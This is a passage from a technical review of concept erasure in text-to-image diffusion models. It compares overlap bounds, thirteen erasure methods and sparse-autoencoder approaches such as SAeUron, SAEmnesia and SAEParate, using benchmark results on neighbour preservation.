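The order of the concepts is fairly stable across settings, but their values are not. The rank correlation between the default setting and every other setting tested is at least 0.80. The value for castle, however, ranges from 0.00 to 0.77 depending on the layer and step, so its minimum damage could be zero or close to that of cat. L would also change, and Wang and colleagues estimated it only for the default setting. They therefore base their claims on the order of the concepts rather than their values.

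Some of the reported details are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that castle's estimate stays at 0.27 when a stricter threshold leaves it only one neighbour. But they also report that each of its six neighbours covers 5% to 12% of the samples, so one neighbour alone couldn't give 0.27. A share of 50 samples should also be a multiple of 0.02, but the reported values 0.27, 0.77, 0.81 and 0.89 are not.

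### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested whether existing methods show the predicted trade-off by using thirteen of them to remove dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each method and target, they generated about 100 pictures from prompts that named the target, 500 of candidate neighbours and 150 of unrelated concepts. They also tested for leakage with indirect prompts that leave out the target's name. They then used CLIP to assign each picture the best match from 65 labels. Neighbour preservation is CLIP's accuracy on the neighbours after removal divided by its accuracy before.

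Of the methods not described in earlier sections, SalUn, CPE, TRUST and STEREO fine-tune the model. SEOT and SAFREE change the text vectors, SLD adds guidance away from the target, and SAeUron switches off features of a sparse autoencoder during generation.

| Method | Target removed | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% |
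| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 18.0% |

(The paper gives STEREO's average removal as 99.8%, but its scores for the five targets average 98.5%.)

No method removed more than 90% of the target concept while preserving more than 80% of neighbouring concepts. TRUST came closest. UCE preserved the most, but its removal varied widely between targets. STEREO learns text vectors that bring the target back and then suppresses the whole space they span, which leaves little of the target or its neighbours. Every method except STEREO preserved unrelated concepts at above 85%, so the damage was mostly limited to concepts near the target.

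Many of the methods clearly fall short of any limit set by overlap, although Wang and colleagues describe them as different points on such a frontier. SAeUron did worse than ESD on both measures. Its average preservation also combines very different results, including 85.6% for cats and 4.3% for dogs. AdvUnlearn and STEREO removed the same share of the targets, but AdvUnlearn preserved about four times as much. Overlap can't explain that difference, because both methods started from the same model and had the same targets.

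Indirect prompts produced the target in 58.7% of pictures from the original model, 27.6% with SAeUron, 10.5% with UCE and 3.5% with STEREO. Wang and colleagues use this rate as a stand-in for ε, but the rate is an average over prompts and ε is a limit for the worst prompt. An average of 3.5% could still include a few prompts that produce the target nearly every time, in which case the bound would impose almost no constraint.

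### Neighbours that are kinds of the target

STEREO preserved 32.0% for castles, the least entangled of the five targets, and the share fell steadily to 1.8% for dogs, the most entangled. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that overlap determines how much damage removal does. They added five more targets to fill gaps in the range of entanglement and tested them with ESD, EraseDiff, SalUn and STEREO.

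The lists of neighbours suggest another explanation, which is that some neighbours are themselves examples of the target. The neighbours of "dog", for instance, are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. The table counts such neighbours for all ten targets, going by ordinary usage, although a few cases are debatable, such as whether a van is a car.

| Target | Estimated overlap | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | Preserved by STEREO |
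|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0% |
| Snake | 0.37 | 7 of 7 | 25.1% |
| Fish | 0.52 | 8 of 8 | 23.2% |
| Tree | 0.63 | 6 of 6 | 26.6% |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 5 of 7 | 19.2% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8% |
| Car | 0.83 | 6 of 7 | 16.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% |

A model that can't draw dogs can't draw labradors either, so perfect removal of "dog" would score 0% on neighbour preservation. STEREO's 1.8% is close to that correct result, while ESD's 93.5% means that nearly all the breeds remained. For some targets, then, a method can't score well on both removal and neighbour preservation. Amara and colleagues, by contrast, count "kitten" among the synonyms that should disappear along with "cat".

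Ranking the original five targets by overlap gives the same order as ranking them by the proportion of their neighbours that are kinds of the target, so either could explain STEREO's fall from 32.0% to 1.8%. The five added targets are more informative because nearly all their neighbours are kinds of the target. From snake to car, the overlap rises from 0.37 to 0.83, but average preservation over the four methods falls only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Overlap may still matter, but its effect looks small here. This comparison is also imperfect, because the methods removed some targets much more thoroughly than others. ESD, for example, removed 97.9% of snakes but only 39.7% of trees.

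Dog breeds and flower species make a fairer test, because no breed is a kind of another. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed two flowers and two breeds, one at a time, with ten methods. Their own method, NLCE, weakens the target's directions in the cross-attention matrices and strengthens those of its neighbours. It then erases what is left of the target, only in the parts of the picture where attention still points to it. These are averages over the four targets for some of the methods:

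| Method | Target removed | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 91% | 56.4% |
| RECE | 100% | 67.5% |
| SLD | 94% | 69.1% |
| GLoCE | 41% | 76.4% |
| NLCE | 93% | 80.3% |

Overall, NLCE narrowly passes both thresholds that all thirteen methods missed. But among the 40 individual combinations of method and target, only NLCE and SLD on the same flower pass both. Removing ten breeds at once was harder. NLCE kept 91.9% of the other breeds recognisable but removed only 73% of the targets, while MACE removed almost everything, including the breeds it should have kept.

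The trade-off is real for close neighbours that are not kinds of the target, but 90% and 80% are not fixed limits. FADE, the method by Thakral and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, easily exceeded both figures in classifier tests on the neighbours it was trained to protect.

### Newer generators and text encoders

All these results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. On SDXL, a larger successor, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, with three targets:

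| Target | Estimated overlap | Target removed | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

Preservation again falls as overlap rises, although there are only three targets. Castle's overlap was different in the older model, at 0.27, so an estimate from one generator may be useless for another. ESD also met both thresholds for cats and castles. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no method with reported results did this for a target with an overlap above 0.37. ESD is a simple method, yet it did better on the newer model, at a higher overlap, than more elaborate methods did on the older one.

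Flux has no separate cross-attention layer to measure, because it processes text and image together. A substitute estimate was near 1 for every pair of concepts, even airplane and teapot, so it can't distinguish entangled concepts from separate ones. ESD removed 78% to 85% of dogs, cats and castles, but preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbouring concepts, compared with more than 95% of unrelated ones.

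Wang and colleagues also applied the same estimate to two text encoders to test whether the overlap is already present in the text vectors. In SDXL's CLIP encoder, nine of ten concepts had an overlap of 1, and castle had 0. In SDXL's denoising network, the overlap was 0.72 for horse, 0.68 for car, 0.60 for dog and 0 for the other seven. Flux uses T5, an encoder from a language model, where the overlap was 0 for all five targets at every layer tested.

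The zeros for T5 need care, because the estimate is 0 by construction when a target has no neighbours. In T5's final layer, even the nearest candidates were 1.6 to 3 times too far from the target to count as neighbours. Even if T5 does separate concepts well, this didn't protect neighbouring concepts in Flux, where ESD damaged them far more than in either version of Stable Diffusion.

Wang and colleagues' results for CLIP appear to conflict with those of Braunstein and colleagues, possibly because the two studies measured separation differently. Braunstein and colleagues tested which attributes, such as having a tail, a linear model confused, and found attributes better separated in CLIP's text vectors than in the U-Net's output. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between whole concepts. Two concepts can be close together and still differ along a direction that a linear model would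 find.

### The coefficient as a forecast

An engineer can estimate κ before changing the model, so κ might help identify which concepts are safe to remove. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) had a similar aim in their earlier work on image classifiers, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. They compared the training images to forget with those to keep, using an entanglement score that divides the spread of activations within each group by the separation between the groups' averages. They then tried to make classifiers forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. Every method did worse on the highly entangled sets than on the less entangled ones. Performance declined most for methods that train the model to give wrong labels, probably because the model also learned to mislabel nearby images.

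Choosing different images can change more than their entanglement, so Wybitul and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the language model instead. Comparing κ across concepts has the same problem, since dogs and castles differ in many other ways. A forecast can still be useful without identifying the cause, as long as it's usually right.

For thorough methods, estimated overlap predicts fairly well how targets rank on neighbour preservation. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between estimated overlap and STEREO's neighbour preservation is −0.81. AdvUnlearn removed at least 96% of each of the original five targets, and its preservation fell in the predicted order, from 83.1% for castles to 63.1% for dogs. For ESD, the correlation over the ten targets is only −0.15. In the detailed results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only combinations to pass both marks were castle with SEOT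 or AdvUnlearn and snake with ESD. Castle and snake are the two targets with the lowest overlap.

The forecast is much less useful for estimating the amount of damage. Castle has the lowest overlap, yet STEREO preserved only 32.0% of castle's neighbours, while SEOT preserved 98.2%. That gap is larger than the gap between any two targets under either method.

Wang and colleagues do offer evidence that the size of the damage follows the bound. With STEREO, the average movement of neighbours' activations was 75.9 for castles and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. If STEREO did only the minimum damage for each target, the formula

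L = κ(1 − ε) / movement

should give the same L every time. It gives between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which they read as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The four animals are so close together that there are effectively only two points, and the other four methods tested gave much less consistent values. The same agreement would appear if STEREO moved every neighbour ten times as far as necessary. The most serious problem is that the movements were measured at a later layer than the overlaps. At that later layer, the overlap is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. When the overlaps are taken from there too, L varies by a factor of more than three, and the rank correlation between overlap and movement drops from 0.90 to 0.60.

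Measuring the overlap can also help in designing a removal method. In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate, for each layer and denoising step, the share o of the target's direction that lies in the space spanned by the directions of kept concepts. They remove a fraction 1 − o of that part from the direction, then subtract the adjusted direction from the activations. For example, if the directions for the target "horse" and the only kept concept, "donkey", have a cosine of 0.8, o is 0.64 and the adjusted direction still has a cosine of 0.65 with "donkey". The method therefore protects kept concepts less when they overlap more with the target, so that enough of the target's direction remains to remove the target.

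In tests by Wu and colleagues, this adjustment improved both the removal of the target and the preservation of other concepts. When they removed Snoopy along the unadjusted direction, CLIP still recognised him in 25.4% of pictures. With the adjustment, this fell to 10.8%, while Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu all stayed at 98.8% or higher and their pictures changed less, so the unadjusted method evidently hadn't reached any limit. Removing Rembrandt left his style recognisable in 2.9% of pictures and the other three painters' styles in at least 96.7%, though the pictures in Van Gogh's style still changed considerably. Nobody has estimated κ for these characters or painters, so they may overlap less than horses and donkeys do.

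Nobody seems to have tested the forecast on harmful content. Wang and colleagues used only everyday objects, and they list styles, identities and harmful content as untested. Some of the same pattern appears for nudity. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that STEREO resisted attempts to recover the erased concept better than the paper's own method did, but damaged other content significantly more. Wu and colleagues reduced the number of exposed body parts in a standard test from 612 to 13 with little effect on results for ordinary captions, but they chose to preserve a person, a dog, a car, a pizza, a train and a bench, most of which are far from the target.

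Estimating κ for nudity would require a list of neighbours closer than these. Whoever compiles the list would first have to decide whether a nude statue, for example, is a neighbour to protect or an instance of nudity to remove, and that decision could change the estimate a lot.

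## Sparse autoencoder features as separable factors

The overlap coefficient describes how far apart a layer's activations lie, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the same activations as sums of features. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a horse or a type of brickwork.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a trained generator without changing the generator's weights. The SAE has many more features than the layer has dimensions, so thousands of concepts could each have their own feature. Only a few features are active at once, so switching one off should leave most pictures unchanged. This makes SAEs the main current substitute for the disentangled latents that older work tried to train from scratch.

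### How SAeUron removes a concept

In *SAeUron* (2025), Cywiński and Deja attached SAEs to two cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one that strongly affects objects and one that strongly affects styles. Each block produces a 16 × 16 grid of activation vectors, and each vector x has 1,280 numbers. The SAE handles every position in the grid separately:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

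The encoder matrix W_enc turns x into values for 20,480 features. The top-k step keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their values, to give a reconstruction x̂. (During training, 32 is only an average over a batch, so detailed parts of a picture can use more features than plain ones.)

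The training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α·L_aux.

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The second gives long-inactive features another chance to become useful. Neither term refers to horses or any other concept, so this training needs no labels.

To find the features for a concept c, Cywiński and Deja score every feature i at every denoising step t:

score = μᵢ(c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(c) − μᵢ(not c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(not c).

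Here μᵢ(c) and μᵢ(not c) are the feature's average values in pictures with and without the concept. If a feature accounts for 2% of all feature activity in pictures of horses and 0.1% in other pictures, its score is 0.019. As with the disentanglement scores, a feature that also responds to donkeys will seem specific to horses if the other pictures contain no donkeys.

During generation, the program changes the value fᵢ of each selected feature to

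γ · μᵢ(c) · fᵢ,

but only where fᵢ is above its average over all pictures. The multiplier γ is negative, so the edit doesn't just switch the feature off. It pushes the activation in the opposite direction. For styles, Cywiński and Deja selected a single feature at each step and set γ to −1. Objects needed about two features on average, with multipliers from −1 to −30.

The selected features seem to track their concepts. Those for "butterfly" were active where the picture showed a butterfly, whatever the style, and a simple classifier could identify objects fairly well from the selected features alone. But the SAEs left 18% to 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The program adds this unexplained part back unchanged to preserve detail, so any trace of the target in it remains after the edit.

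### Scores for single styles and objects

The SAE studies mostly use UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark that supplied the removal and retain accuracies for ESD. They test 50 styles and 20 objects, with prompts such as "An image of Horses in Cubism style". The benchmark also includes a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on these styles and objects.

Styles are easier to remove than objects. SAeUron removed the target style from 95.8% of pictures, while the classifiers still recognised 99.1% of other styles and 99.4% of objects. ESD removed the target style slightly more often but preserved other styles much less well.

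SAeUron's scores for objects vary by source. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* quotes SAeUron's published results and reports similar ones from rerunning its code. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used the publicly released SAEs and got quite different results. An early version of *SAeUron* gives a third set of scores.

| Source of SAeUron's score | Target removed | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
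|---|---|---|---|
| Published result, quoted in *Disentangled Sparse Representations* | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| New run in the same paper | 77.4% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| Early version by Cywiński and Deja | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

Different multipliers probably explain part of this. They average about −12 in the early version and −21 in the run by Cassano and colleagues, and stronger suppression should remove more of the target but also damage more of everything else. The choice of baseline affects how later methods compare, because SAeUron's three scores average 90.0% in the published result and 82.3% in the run by Cassano and colleagues.

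SAeUron also works much better on concepts that the SAE saw in training. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those styles but only 51.0% of the others. So although the training uses no labels, somebody still has to choose prompts that cover the target concept.

### Why sparse features can still be shared

Sparsity limits how many features are active at once, but it doesn't require each feature to belong to one concept. Suppose horses usually appear with saddles. Separate horse and saddle features would take up two of the 32 available places. A single feature for a saddled horse would take up one and still reconstruct most of the pictures well. Suppressing that feature to remove the horse would also remove the saddle.

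Conversely, several features can each cover part of one concept, which is called feature splitting. In the terms used for disentangled latents, features shared between concepts are a failure of modularity, and split features are a failure of completeness.

In SAeUron's object SAE, Cassano and colleagues found ten denoising steps at which the same feature was the most active one for both cats and dogs.

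Removing several concepts in sequence can severely damage the ones meant to be kept. *Disentangled Sparse Representations* used SAeUron to remove buildings, bears, birds, butterflies and cats, adding one target at a time. Average accuracy on the retained styles and objects fell from 97.9% after the first removal to 87.3% after the third, 18.4% after the fourth and 5.0% after the fifth. Shared features may have caused the drop, but so may the accumulated size of the edits. Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects with SAeUron, most of them not among these five, and still measured 48.4% accuracy on retained concepts.

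### One feature for each concept

SAEmnesia, the method by Cassano and colleagues, uses labels to concentrate each concept in one feature. It starts from an SAE trained without labels and assigns each object and style the feature with the highest score. Training then continues with three additional terms:

1. For every concept c in the prompt, the assignment loss is −log σ(v_c), where v_c is the value of the assigned feature before the top-k step and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when v_c is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly.
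2. A decorrelation term discourages the features for objects from rising and falling together with those for styles.
3. A general penalty on activity keeps most features near zero.

The labels come from the prompts, so nobody has to annotate pictures. But every position in a picture gets the same labels, so a patch of sky above a horse counts as an example of "horse".

To remove a concept with SAEmnesia, an engineer only has to choose the multiplier for one feature. Cassano and colleagues tried seven settings per concept, compared with the 210 combinations of features and multipliers required for SAeUron. SAEmnesia removed 94.7% of target objects, while 91.4% of other objects and 88.5% of styles were still recognised. The average of these three figures, 91.5%, is 9.2 points above Cassano and colleagues' own run of SAeUron, but only 1.5 points above SAeUron's published result.

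Assigning each concept a single feature doesn't prevent that feature from responding to other concepts. The assignment loss rewards the cat feature for responding to cats but doesn't penalise it for responding to dogs. The decorrelation term doesn't help either, because it compares objects only with styles. In the final version of SAEmnesia, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at ten steps, the same number as before. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere.

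Two other versions reduced this overlap to zero but performed worse overall. One kept only 57.7% of styles recognisable and the other removed only 66.9% of targets, so separating cats from dogs was evidently not enough to make removal clean.

A single feature also worked poorly for nudity. In a standard test, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in pictures from the original model and 47 after SAEmnesia suppressed one feature. Suppressing two features lowered the count to 9, while SAeUron needed 205 features to lower it to 18.

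### Training the features apart

SAEParate, the method in *Disentangled Sparse Representations*, addresses the missing penalty. It allows a concept to use several features but trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of activity. For each training picture, the program averages the feature values over all positions, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention points to the concept's word. It then scales the result to length 1, giving a vector uᵢ. For two pictures i and j of the same concept, the contrastive loss is

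−log [exp(uᵢ·uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / τ)],

where k runs over all the other pictures in the batch and τ is 0.07. Suppose the batch contains one horse, i, and two other pictures. The second horse has similarity 0.9 to the first, and a dog has similarity 0.8. The loss is then about 0.21. If training lowers the dog's similarity to 0.2, the loss falls almost to zero.

SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder, because a single linear step may be unable to separate related concepts. An ablation on one-eighth of the training prompts tested the two changes separately. The last column shows how similar the average patterns of different concepts are, so lower is better.

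| SAE | Target removed | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.73 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.8% | 95.2% | 91.6% | 0.71 |
| Hidden layer only | 47.6% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.64 |
| Both | 95.6% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 0.06 |

The concepts separated clearly only when the SAE had both changes. But separation and removal are only loosely related, since the contrastive loss alone raised removal by almost 26 points while hardly changing the similarity between concepts. Other concepts were preserved no better than with the ordinary SAE, and styles were preserved slightly less well. This is still a better trade-off, because stronger suppression usually does more damage to the content that should be kept.

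With the full training set, SAEParate removed 95.2% of target objects, while 95.9% of other objects and 94.3% of styles were still recognised. It removed 99.6% of target styles, while 99.2% of other styles and 98.3% of objects were still recognised. Training SAeUron for as long as SAEParate made little difference, so longer training doesn't explain SAEParate's improvement over SAeUron.

The researchers also counted how many selected features each pair of objects shared. In their main comparison the count fell to zero, and across all 20 objects it fell considerably. The count covers only the one to four features selected for each object, and only labeled objects. The separation made the SAE slightly less accurate, with 21.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 17.2%.

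Like SAEmnesia, SAEParate takes its labels from prompts. It doesn't need a label for every concept, since two groups, "forget" and "retain", are enough to define which pictures belong together. When trained on half of the styles, it removed 72.6% of the unseen ones, compared with 51.0% for SAeUron, but it preserved only 68.5% of the other styles.

Results on newer generators are much weaker. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia removed 63.6% of targets but kept only 45.2% of other objects recognisable. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, SAEParate removed 71.7% and kept 60.3%, while SAeUron removed 43.3% and kept 70.8%. These figures are rough because the classifiers were trained on UnlearnCanvas pictures, which look different from those the newer generators produce. Still, nearly all the evidence for clean removal with SAEs comes from a generator fine-tuned on the same objects and styles used in the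 tests.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Even a feature that responds only to horses may be a poor way to remove them. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on SAEmnesia, tested this in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They recorded activations with and without suppression, using each method's median multiplier. After suppression, 27.6% of individual values fell outside the unedited model's range with SAeUron, and 28.0% did with SAEmnesia. Activation vectors normally have lengths around 100, but some reached 1,000 after suppression.

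Suppose a horse feature averages 3 in horse pictures and has a value of 4 at some position. With γ = −20, the suppression rule changes that value to −20 × 3 × 4 = −240. Feature directions have length 1, so the edit moves the activation by 244, more than twice its normal length. The generator's later layers have had no training on activations like this. Setting the feature to zero would move the activation by only 4.

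As a result, the edited pictures often contain artefacts, such as large grey patches that break with the surrounding style. A vision-language model found artefacts in 2% of pictures from the unedited model, 57% of those edited with SAeUron and 49.8% of those edited with SAEmnesia. These figures are probably underestimates, because on a smaller set of SAEmnesia pictures, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7%, while the vision-language model found them in 39.5%.

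These artefacts also cast doubt on the removal scores. A picture with a grey patch in place of the bird counts as a successful removal, and 98% of SAeUron's pictures had artefacts when the target was "bird". Attempts to bring back a removed concept are also hard to score, because the classifier has to name some object and may name the target by chance in a picture without one. One automatic attack lowered SAeUron's removal score for objects from 83.7% to 34.2%, but Cywiński and Deja found that the attacked pictures looked little more like the target than before.

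Cassano and colleagues propose using the SAE only as a detector. At each denoising step, their method, patch embedding replacement, works as follows:

1. Mark every position where at least one of the target's features is above its average.
2. Mark the neighbouring positions too, since traces of the object spread beyond its outline.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same picture.

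Patch replacement uses only activations that the generator has just produced, and it needs no multiplier. The share of pictures with artefacts fell from 57% to 16.3% with SAeUron's features and from 49.8% to 15.5% with SAEmnesia's. For birds it fell from 98.0% to 3.9%, but for dogs it fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. In a direct comparison with SAEmnesia's usual suppression, people chose patch replacement in 95.5% of the cases where they had a preference, but they rated both pictures as bad in about a fifth of all judgements.

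| Features and edit | Target removed | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, suppression | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| SAEmnesia, suppression | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% |

Patch replacement helped styles a lot, which makes sense because the new activations come from the same picture and already carry its style. It didn't help other objects much, and with SAeUron's features it made them worse. If a feature responds to both cats and dogs, a detector built on it will replace both. Patch replacement therefore avoids much of the damage from extreme activations, but it still depends on features that distinguish the target from similar concepts.

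Nobody has made the same measurements for SAEParate. Most of its multipliers for objects are between −0.1 and −1, which should keep activations closer to their normal range.

### Removing one person and sparing similar people

Another way to avoid extreme activations is to limit the edit. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, do this for public figures, with an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They compare prompts that name the target with prompts that don't, and select 48 features that differ strongly and consistently. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d of length 1 for each word position. For a new prompt with feature values z, the program calculates

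a = max((z − μ) · d, 0),

z′ = z − s·a·d,

where μ is the average for prompts that don't name the target and s is a strength between 0 and 1. At full strength, the target's component falls to the average for other prompts and no further. A prompt with no sign of the target stays as it was.

Shivam and colleagues removed eight people from an image generator, one at a time, and checked how each removal affected four neighbours, who were associated with the target and looked similar in pictures. Barack Obama's neighbours, for example, included Joe Biden. A face-recognition model compared faces generated before and after each edit, with the same prompt and starting noise. The neighbours changed much less than the targets, with an average similarity of 0.76 compared with 0.16, where 1 would mean no change.

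These averages cover only 38 target faces and 56 neighbour faces, and the program found no face in 20.8% of the edited target pictures. Some targets were also weak tests because the original model didn't draw them consistently.

The SAE was responsible for only part of this success. When Shivam and colleagues applied the same limited edit directly to the text encoder's activations, it removed the targets slightly better but preserved the neighbours less well. In this separate test, the neighbours' face similarity was 0.85 with the SAE and 0.72 without it.

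The people in each pair were also not very close in the text encoder, with a cosine of 0.39 for Obama and Biden, 0.46 for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and 0.51 for Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman. By the linear calculation used for the horse and the donkey, keeping a neighbour unchanged makes the edit only 15% larger when its cosine with the target is 0.5, compared with 67% at 0.8. Even so, Shivam and colleagues single out Ronaldo and Messi as a more entangled pair, for which side effects remain possible.

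### Close neighbours and the overlap bound

UnlearnCanvas is a poor test of the bound that Wang and colleagues derived from overlap, so scores above 90% for both removal and preservation are weak evidence against it. The benchmark's 20 objects, which include sandwiches, waterfalls, jellyfish and statues, were not chosen for their overlap, and only a few pairs, such as cats and dogs, are close.

SalUn's results show how much the choice of concepts affects the score. On UnlearnCanvas, it kept 96.4% of other objects recognisable after removing one, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison of thirteen methods, it preserved only 58.4% of neighbouring concepts. SAeUron's figures are similar, at 95.5% in its published result and 59.0% in that comparison. Some of the neighbours were kinds of the target, so the lower figures exaggerate the damage. The comparison did not include SAEmnesia or SAEParate.

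Two concepts can have separate SAE features and a high overlap coefficient, because their activations can lie close together but still differ in a small, consistent way that an SAE can use to separate them.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations* includes two tests on much more similar concepts. In the first, the researchers treated "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate concepts and removed one at a time. The original model's pictures produced 340 detections of exposed female breasts or genitals. When "naked woman" was removed, 253 of these detections remained with SAeUron and 89 with SAEParate. When "naked man" was removed, SAEParate eliminated all the male detections, though there had been only 14. The female detections also fell, from 340 to 266, so the features clearly distinguished the two concepts but did not fully separate them.

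The second test comes closest to challenging the bound. The researchers removed golden retrievers and tried to keep 13 other dog breeds, none of which is a kind of golden retriever. For training, they labelled the golden retrievers "forget" and all the other breeds "retain".

| Method | Golden retriever removed | Other breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 75.0% | 33.1% |
| TRUST | 100% | 68.8% |
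| SAEParate | 100% | 77.2% |

SAEParate did far better than SAeUron on both measures, so training the features apart helped. It also did better than TRUST, one of the stronger methods in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. But more than a fifth of the pictures of other breeds were not recognisable as the right breed. The comparison includes no score for the unedited model, so editing may not have caused some of these failures.

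Some of this damage may be unavoidable, but the result doesn't establish how much. Nobody has estimated the overlap for golden retrievers, and the test covers one target, with neighbours that the SAE had learned to protect. In a similar test, FADE, which uses no SAE, kept 93.3% of the closest neighbours recognisable. That test used different classes and classifiers, but SAEParate's 77.2% is unlikely to be the most that any method could preserve.

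## Harmful concepts that are combinations of harmless ones

Some pictures are harmful only because they combine harmless concepts. Children and alcohol are each harmless in a picture, but most companies would not want their image generator to show a child drinking alcohol. Golden retrievers could have their own latent, but a child drinking alcohol corresponds to two factors, so it doesn't meet the first condition for clean removal, which is that the harmful concept corresponds to a single factor.

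### Two harmless factors

A perfectly disentangled generator might have a latent a that is 1 if the picture contains a child and 0 if not, and a latent b that is 1 if it contains alcohol and 0 if not. Suppose that only pictures with (a, b) = (1, 1) are harmful. Holding either latent at 0 removes all of them, but holding a at 0 also removes every picture of children in a classroom or at a birthday party, and holding b at 0 also removes every picture of a restaurant table with a bottle of wine on it.

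More elaborate edits also fail if they change each latent separately. Let the edit replace a with f(a) and b with g(b). Leaving pictures with only a child unchanged requires f(1) = 1, and leaving pictures with only alcohol unchanged requires g(1) = 1. But then pictures with both, (1, 1), are also unchanged.

Subtracting a direction fails for a similar reason. A linear edit (with or without an added constant) that leaves (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged also leaves every other point unchanged, including (1, 1). LEACE, the smallest linear edit that hides a concept from linear classifiers, therefore has to damage something harmless. Suppose that a tenth of pictures contain a child and a tenth contain alcohol, independently. LEACE moves the harmful pictures to (0.1, 0.1), as intended, but it also moves pictures with only a child to (0.6, −0.4). This reduces their child factor by 40% and gives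 them a negative amount of alcohol, which did not occur in the generator's training data.

Sparing the harmless pictures takes a rule that reads both latents, such as

a′ = a · (1 − b), b′ = b.

This turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and leaves the other three cases unchanged. The product a · b is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one latent depends on the value of the other. The engineer could equally well remove the alcohol and keep the child, but has to remove one of them, because any picture with both contains the combination.

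Disentanglement still makes the combination easy to detect, because the linear test a + b > 1.5 picks out the harmful pictures. With reliable latents for a thousand concepts, an engineer could forbid a new pair by writing one more test, without collecting examples of that pair.

Such a test can be too broad. A picture of a child at a table where adults are drinking wine also has a = b = 1. Distinguishing it from a harmful picture requires knowing who is holding the glass, which is a relation between the child and the wine rather than a property of either.

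A combination of two concepts is present exactly when both concepts are, so nobody can change it without changing at least one of them. Giving the combination a third latent therefore wouldn't make it a separate factor in the sense that horses and lighting are, although a feature that responds only to the combination may still be useful.

### Objects and styles in pairs

UnlearnCanvas tests whether methods can remove combinations of concepts, using harmless material. Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 50 of the benchmark's 1,200 object-style combinations, such as dogs in cartoon style. In that example, a method should remove cartoon dogs but keep cartoons of other things, dogs in other styles, and everything else.

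A picture counts as erased only if the classifiers find neither the target object nor the target style in it. The rule a′ = a · (1 − b) would score zero because it would turn a cartoon dog into a cartoon of something else, which still has the target style. The removal score therefore favours edits that destroy both the object and the style in the target picture, while the other scores require both to survive in other pictures.

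The researchers behind SAEParate ran this test on their own method, SAeUron and SAEmnesia. The table adds two older methods from the original benchmark.

| Method | Pair removed | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
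| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

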